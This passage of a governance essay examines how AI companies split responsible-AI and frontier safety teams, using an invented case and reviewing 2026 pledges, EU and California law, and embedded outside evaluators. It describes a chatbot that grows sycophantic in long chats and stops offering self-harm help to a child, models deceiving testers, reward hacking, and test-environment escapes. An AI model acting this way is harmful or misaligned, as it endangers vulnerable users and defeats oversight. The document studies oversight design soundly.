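Each team also has reason to fear being absorbed by the other. Roytburg and Miller describe a worry about "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until speculative dangers are dealt with. A responsible-AI team might also be left adjusting the model's tone, with no chance to question whether a product should exist. Frontier safety researchers could end up handling content complaints while their long-term research falls behind. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that people can invoke the other side's concerns as cover without changing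 their own methods or priorities. A merged department could easily do this by naming both fields in its title but funding only one side's tests.

These arguments support shared tests and a single owner for each problem that involves both fields, but they give much weaker support for a single department. A board may do better to choose a structure for each duty. Help with early product design belongs inside the product group, the final test before release belongs outside the group that built the model, and long-term alignment research needs a protected budget and close access to the largest models. This makes the organization chart more complicated, so the company should publish who owns what.

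### A companion chatbot harms a child

An invented case shows how the designs differ. A company's companion chatbot remembers its users and will talk for as long as they like. A 14-year-old who claimed to be 19 uses it for four hours a night. The longer a conversation gets, the more the model agrees with whatever the user says. When the child writes about self-harm, the model responds sympathetically but no longer suggests a helpline or a trusted adult. The child ends up in the hospital, and a parent writes to customer support.

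A proper fix needs trust and safety to improve the age check, alignment researchers to retrain the model so that it keeps its safeguards in long conversations, and the product group to limit how long young users can talk to it.

With separate teams, support sends the complaint to the responsible-AI team because the product is already in use. The team reproduces the fault within a week and asks for retraining. The alignment researchers report to a different head and their risk list covers only mass harm, so the request waits behind work on the next model. The case stalls even though each department has done its job correctly, because each head decides only part of the repair and the first manager above them all may be the chief executive.

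One head over both teams can assign the reviewers and the alignment researchers to the problem on the same day. The danger is that the head may prioritize badly. If a biology test for the next launch needs the same people, one injured child may seem minor compared with a possible epidemic. After a newspaper reports the case, the head might make the opposite mistake and take testers off biology for a month. Outsiders wouldn't see either decision. The head also can't impose a time limit on the product without stop authority, and would have to wait for the product chief to do it.

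An embedded specialist may notice the problem before the parent writes, because the product's logs show accounts that are inactive during school hours and active most of the night. The head of the product then decides what to do. If the company judges that manager by how much time users spend in the app, the limit is likely to stall. Meanwhile, nobody tells the specialist in the group that trains the model, and a homework helper built on the same model keeps the same fault.

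If there is also a central office, the specialist reports to both it and the product head. The office searches the company's other products, finds the same fault in the homework helper and asks for one retraining to fix both. If the office has the authority to suspend long sessions for accounts that look underage, it can protect other children within a day. If it can only advise, it has to send the case back to the product head, although with better evidence. The case can also stall if the specialist and the office each assume the other has raised the alarm.

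The central office handles this case best, mainly because it finds the second product. That advantage matters much less if the office can't stop anything. When the parent is the first to notice, every design also depends on a support worker who may know nothing about AI risk. If that person files the message as an account problem, none of the teams will see it. A board can easily check this by having someone send a realistic test complaint and counting the days until it reaches a person who can change the product.

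## Checking the structure against current pledges and laws

Six AI companies now have deadlines for putting parts of their risk structure in place. On September 29, 2026, their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI of every kind. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft is not on the list, so anyone checking its structure has to rely on the company's own policies and the law.

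### What the six companies promised

The accord is two pages long, and one of them is for signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models promise four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
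4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure problems get fixed

This looks much like the three-lines model from banking. But in the clauses quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), "independent" describes the auditor and the board committee but not the internal team, so a company could keep its promise even if that team reports to the head of research.

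That matters because the internal team is the only one of the three checks that operates every day. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face attack, while executives called for faster testing.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. When asked about bad actors, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead consumers about their practices. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories accepted that it may later make sense to turn the measures into law. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs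 sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump was also considering a 10-person board to police AI safety.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, replaces it on the December list of companies.

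These deadlines are easier to meet than they sound. A company's existing safety team could count as a team that "monitors model safety", whereas the accord calls for a team that checks whether the monitoring works. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, so the contract's scope and the first report's due date are more informative than the auditor's name.

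### Which risks the accord covers

The accord's controls cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". Companies must also make sure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a response to the year's escapes from test environments. The published quotations do not mention bias, discrimination, fairness or privacy. The text is only about a page long, so reporters would probably have mentioned a clause on bias.

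Because the word "like" leaves the list open, a company could reasonably treat biased behavior as a failure of alignment, but nobody could hold it to that reading.

An earlier set of White House pledges did include bias. In 2023, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and later Nvidia promised the Biden administration that they would prioritize research on societal risks, including harmful bias and discrimination. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law, so it is still fair to ask five of the accord's six signatories what they have done to keep this promise. But the promise was about research, so a company could keep it by publishing papers on bias without testing its next product for it.

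### Duties under European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter sets out four jobs in managing severe risks:

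- Oversight, by the board or another independent body
- Ownership, by the executives who run research and product development, and managers under them
- Support and monitoring, by at least one executive who does not run research or product development
- Assurance, by someone such as a head of internal audit, who informs the board or the other independent body

The condition on the monitoring executive closes the gap in the accord. Mia Glaese, for example, could not be OpenAI's monitoring executive, because her post covers both research and safety. OpenAI's newer framework provides for legal and compliance reviews, which the company may intend to satisfy the code. An auditor should ask which executive holds the monitoring job and what else that person runs.

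Signatories also agree to give these people enough staff, money, computing power and information. Google's statement that it has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" closely follows the code's wording, which may be why the statement is so general.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, largely lets companies choose their own structure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices that make sure staff carry it out. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The developer must also give certain staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly.

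The law's special protection for whistleblowers covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This would normally include a biology tester but not a fairness auditor. Other California law protects employees who report illegal conduct, including discrimination, so a fairness auditor has the least protection when the gap they find is harmful but legal.

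The European code gives bias a small place, and California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves it out. The code always treats four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination appears only in a longer list of other risks for developers to consider. California's definition requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a hiring tool could wrongly reject a million women in separate decisions without meeting it.

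### Who handles discrimination law

Discrimination law is older and mostly applies to particular decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to. The first duty often falls on the employer or bank using the software, and inside the developer the work usually goes to product lawyers, the privacy office and the team selling the tool. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which take effect later, work in a similar way. A supplier of hiring software must examine its data for bias and keep a quality system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. That supplier may be a customer of the company that trained the model. Duball notes that state legislatures have also concentrated on specific subjects, especially chatbots and automated decisions.

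However, legal staff can't simply replace fairness auditors. In the first round of the hiring audit described earlier, the software passed 92% of qualified men and 80% of qualified women, so the women's rate was 87% of the men's. A traditional rule of thumb in US employment cases treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. A lawyer who applied only that rule would see no problem, but a fairness auditor would see that the software rejected 120 more qualified women than men.

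### Do the rules keep the teams apart?

None of these rules requires separate teams. One department could run the controls for both kinds of harm, and one board committee could hear about both. The division also predates the rules by years, so they can't have caused it.

Current pledges and laws probably make the division between responsible-AI and frontier safety work harder to undo. A manager with one vacancy and a December deadline for cyber controls has a good reason to hire a cyber specialist. The frontier safety team then gets an outside auditor and regular meetings with directors, while the fairness team gets neither. Over several years, this could produce two sets of records, two reporting routes and two groups of outside experts who seldom meet each other.

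The law on bias, however, has more force than the accord. Someone who loses a job because of a discriminatory tool may be able to sue, but nobody can sue a company just for breaking a moral promise to the president. A strong legal department may therefore protect fairness work better than a place in the accord would. But that protection depends on someone discovering the harm, and a rejected applicant rarely learns how the software scored anyone else.

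The European code gives responsible-AI and frontier safety teams the most opportunity to work together, because developers must consider discrimination when they look for further systemic risks. An auditor can ask for the record of that step. If the frontier safety team ruled out discrimination without consulting anyone who runs fairness audits, the code has done little to connect the two teams.

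### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies brought in outsiders before the December deadlines. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had employee-like access to the company. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

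Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. A report METR published in November is a mildly encouraging early sign. It covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development, and it raised concern in the field about how close companies are to AI that builds its own successors. A company trying to suppress bad news would probably have preferred a less alarming report.

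OpenAI's program is more restricted. In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, the company named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the program as a way of keeping its commitments under the accord, a claim Mowshowitz found plausible.

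The best argument for having assessors inside a company is that they can test a model while it is still being developed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. The Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so such a test could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and those are hard to examine from outside.

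Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors, looking at training, evaluations and use inside the company. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work.

The assessors' contact with staff is limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that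 assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Von Arx's objection is serious for anyone judging a company's structure, because staff are the best check on its documents and may keep quiet if they have to go through the company first.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will examine OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access.

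Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also may not publish any results about internal-only models. Suppose it finds that a released model deceives its testers in 1% of runs and an internal one does so in 8%. The public report could include only the 1% figure. It would be accurate, but readers would be far too reassured about what was happening inside the company.

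The board's Safety and Security Committee will get the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. This is a strength because a warning can reach directors without passing through the head of research. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and can say publicly if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The list is worth reading before the findings.

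Transluce's six weeks should end in mid-January, so the committee could have its findings before January 31, the accord's target date for a board meeting. Apollo's four months will run past that date. Neither organization is assessing bias, which is also missing from the subjects OpenAI gave for the whole program.

### A checklist and an invented developer

These questions test a company's structure against the accord while also covering what the accord leaves out:

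1. What controls does the company have for each risk, and do they operate during training as well as after release?
2. Who checks the controls, and does that person's manager also run research or a product?
3. What does the outside auditor's contract cover, and when is the first report due?
4. Who can remove something from the auditor's report, and who sees the full version?
5. Who writes the reports that the board committee reads?
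6. What are the answers to the first five questions for bias?

A hypothetical developer has 24 frontier safety staff under its chief research officer and 10 responsible-AI staff under its general counsel, and it has signed the accord. In late December, a director goes through the checklist and gets these answers.

| Question | Severe risks | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Filters, and monitoring of training and use | An audit before launch, nothing afterward |
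| Internal check | Four of the 24 safety staff, under the same chief research officer | None |
| Outside auditor | Covers cyber, biological and chemical controls; no date for a report | Not in the contract |
| Full version of the audit | Chief research officer | No audit |
| Report to the board | Quarterly, from the chief research officer | A yearly list of lawsuits, from the general counsel |

For severe risks, the company has the first three layers, though its auditor has not yet reported. The last layer is incomplete because the auditor's findings reach the board committee only through the chief research officer. The company can still truthfully announce on December 31 that it has an internal team and an auditor.

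The internal check is weak because the chief research officer manages both the four checkers and the people whose work they check. Suppose the checkers stage 20 harmless imitation attacks during a training run and the monitoring catches 14. Fixing the monitoring would delay the run by two weeks, so the chief research officer decides to fix it afterward and tells the board that monitoring covers all training. The statement is accurate, but the directors don't learn that the monitoring missed six attacks.

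The company can fix this without moving the whole frontier safety team. The four checkers could report to a chief risk officer who runs neither research nor a product, which would also fit the European code. The other 20 staff would stay close to the models. The auditor's contract should set a date for the first report and allow the auditor to send the full version straight to the committee.

The responsible-AI team is more independent of developers, since the general counsel doesn't have to ship anything. But hardly anyone hears about the team's findings. During the year it audited 40 products and found serious gaps in nine. Engineers fixed six before launch, and the other three launched with their gaps. A rejected applicant sued over one of them. The board's list therefore has one lawsuit on it, and the directors don't know about the other two products.

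The general counsel may have a good professional reason to keep that list short. A written record of a known gap could help the next person who sues, and lawyers may limit who sees a finding to keep it confidential in court. These precautions make sense for managing lawsuits, but they leave directors poorly informed when they need to know about the harm before anyone sues.

The committee could fix most of this by asking for one more page each quarter. That page would list the number of products audited, the serious gaps found and the launches that went ahead anyway, with the name of the executive who accepted each one. The company could also pay the outside auditor to repeat five of the 40 audits. Directors could then ask about both the six missed attacks and the three launches at the January meeting.
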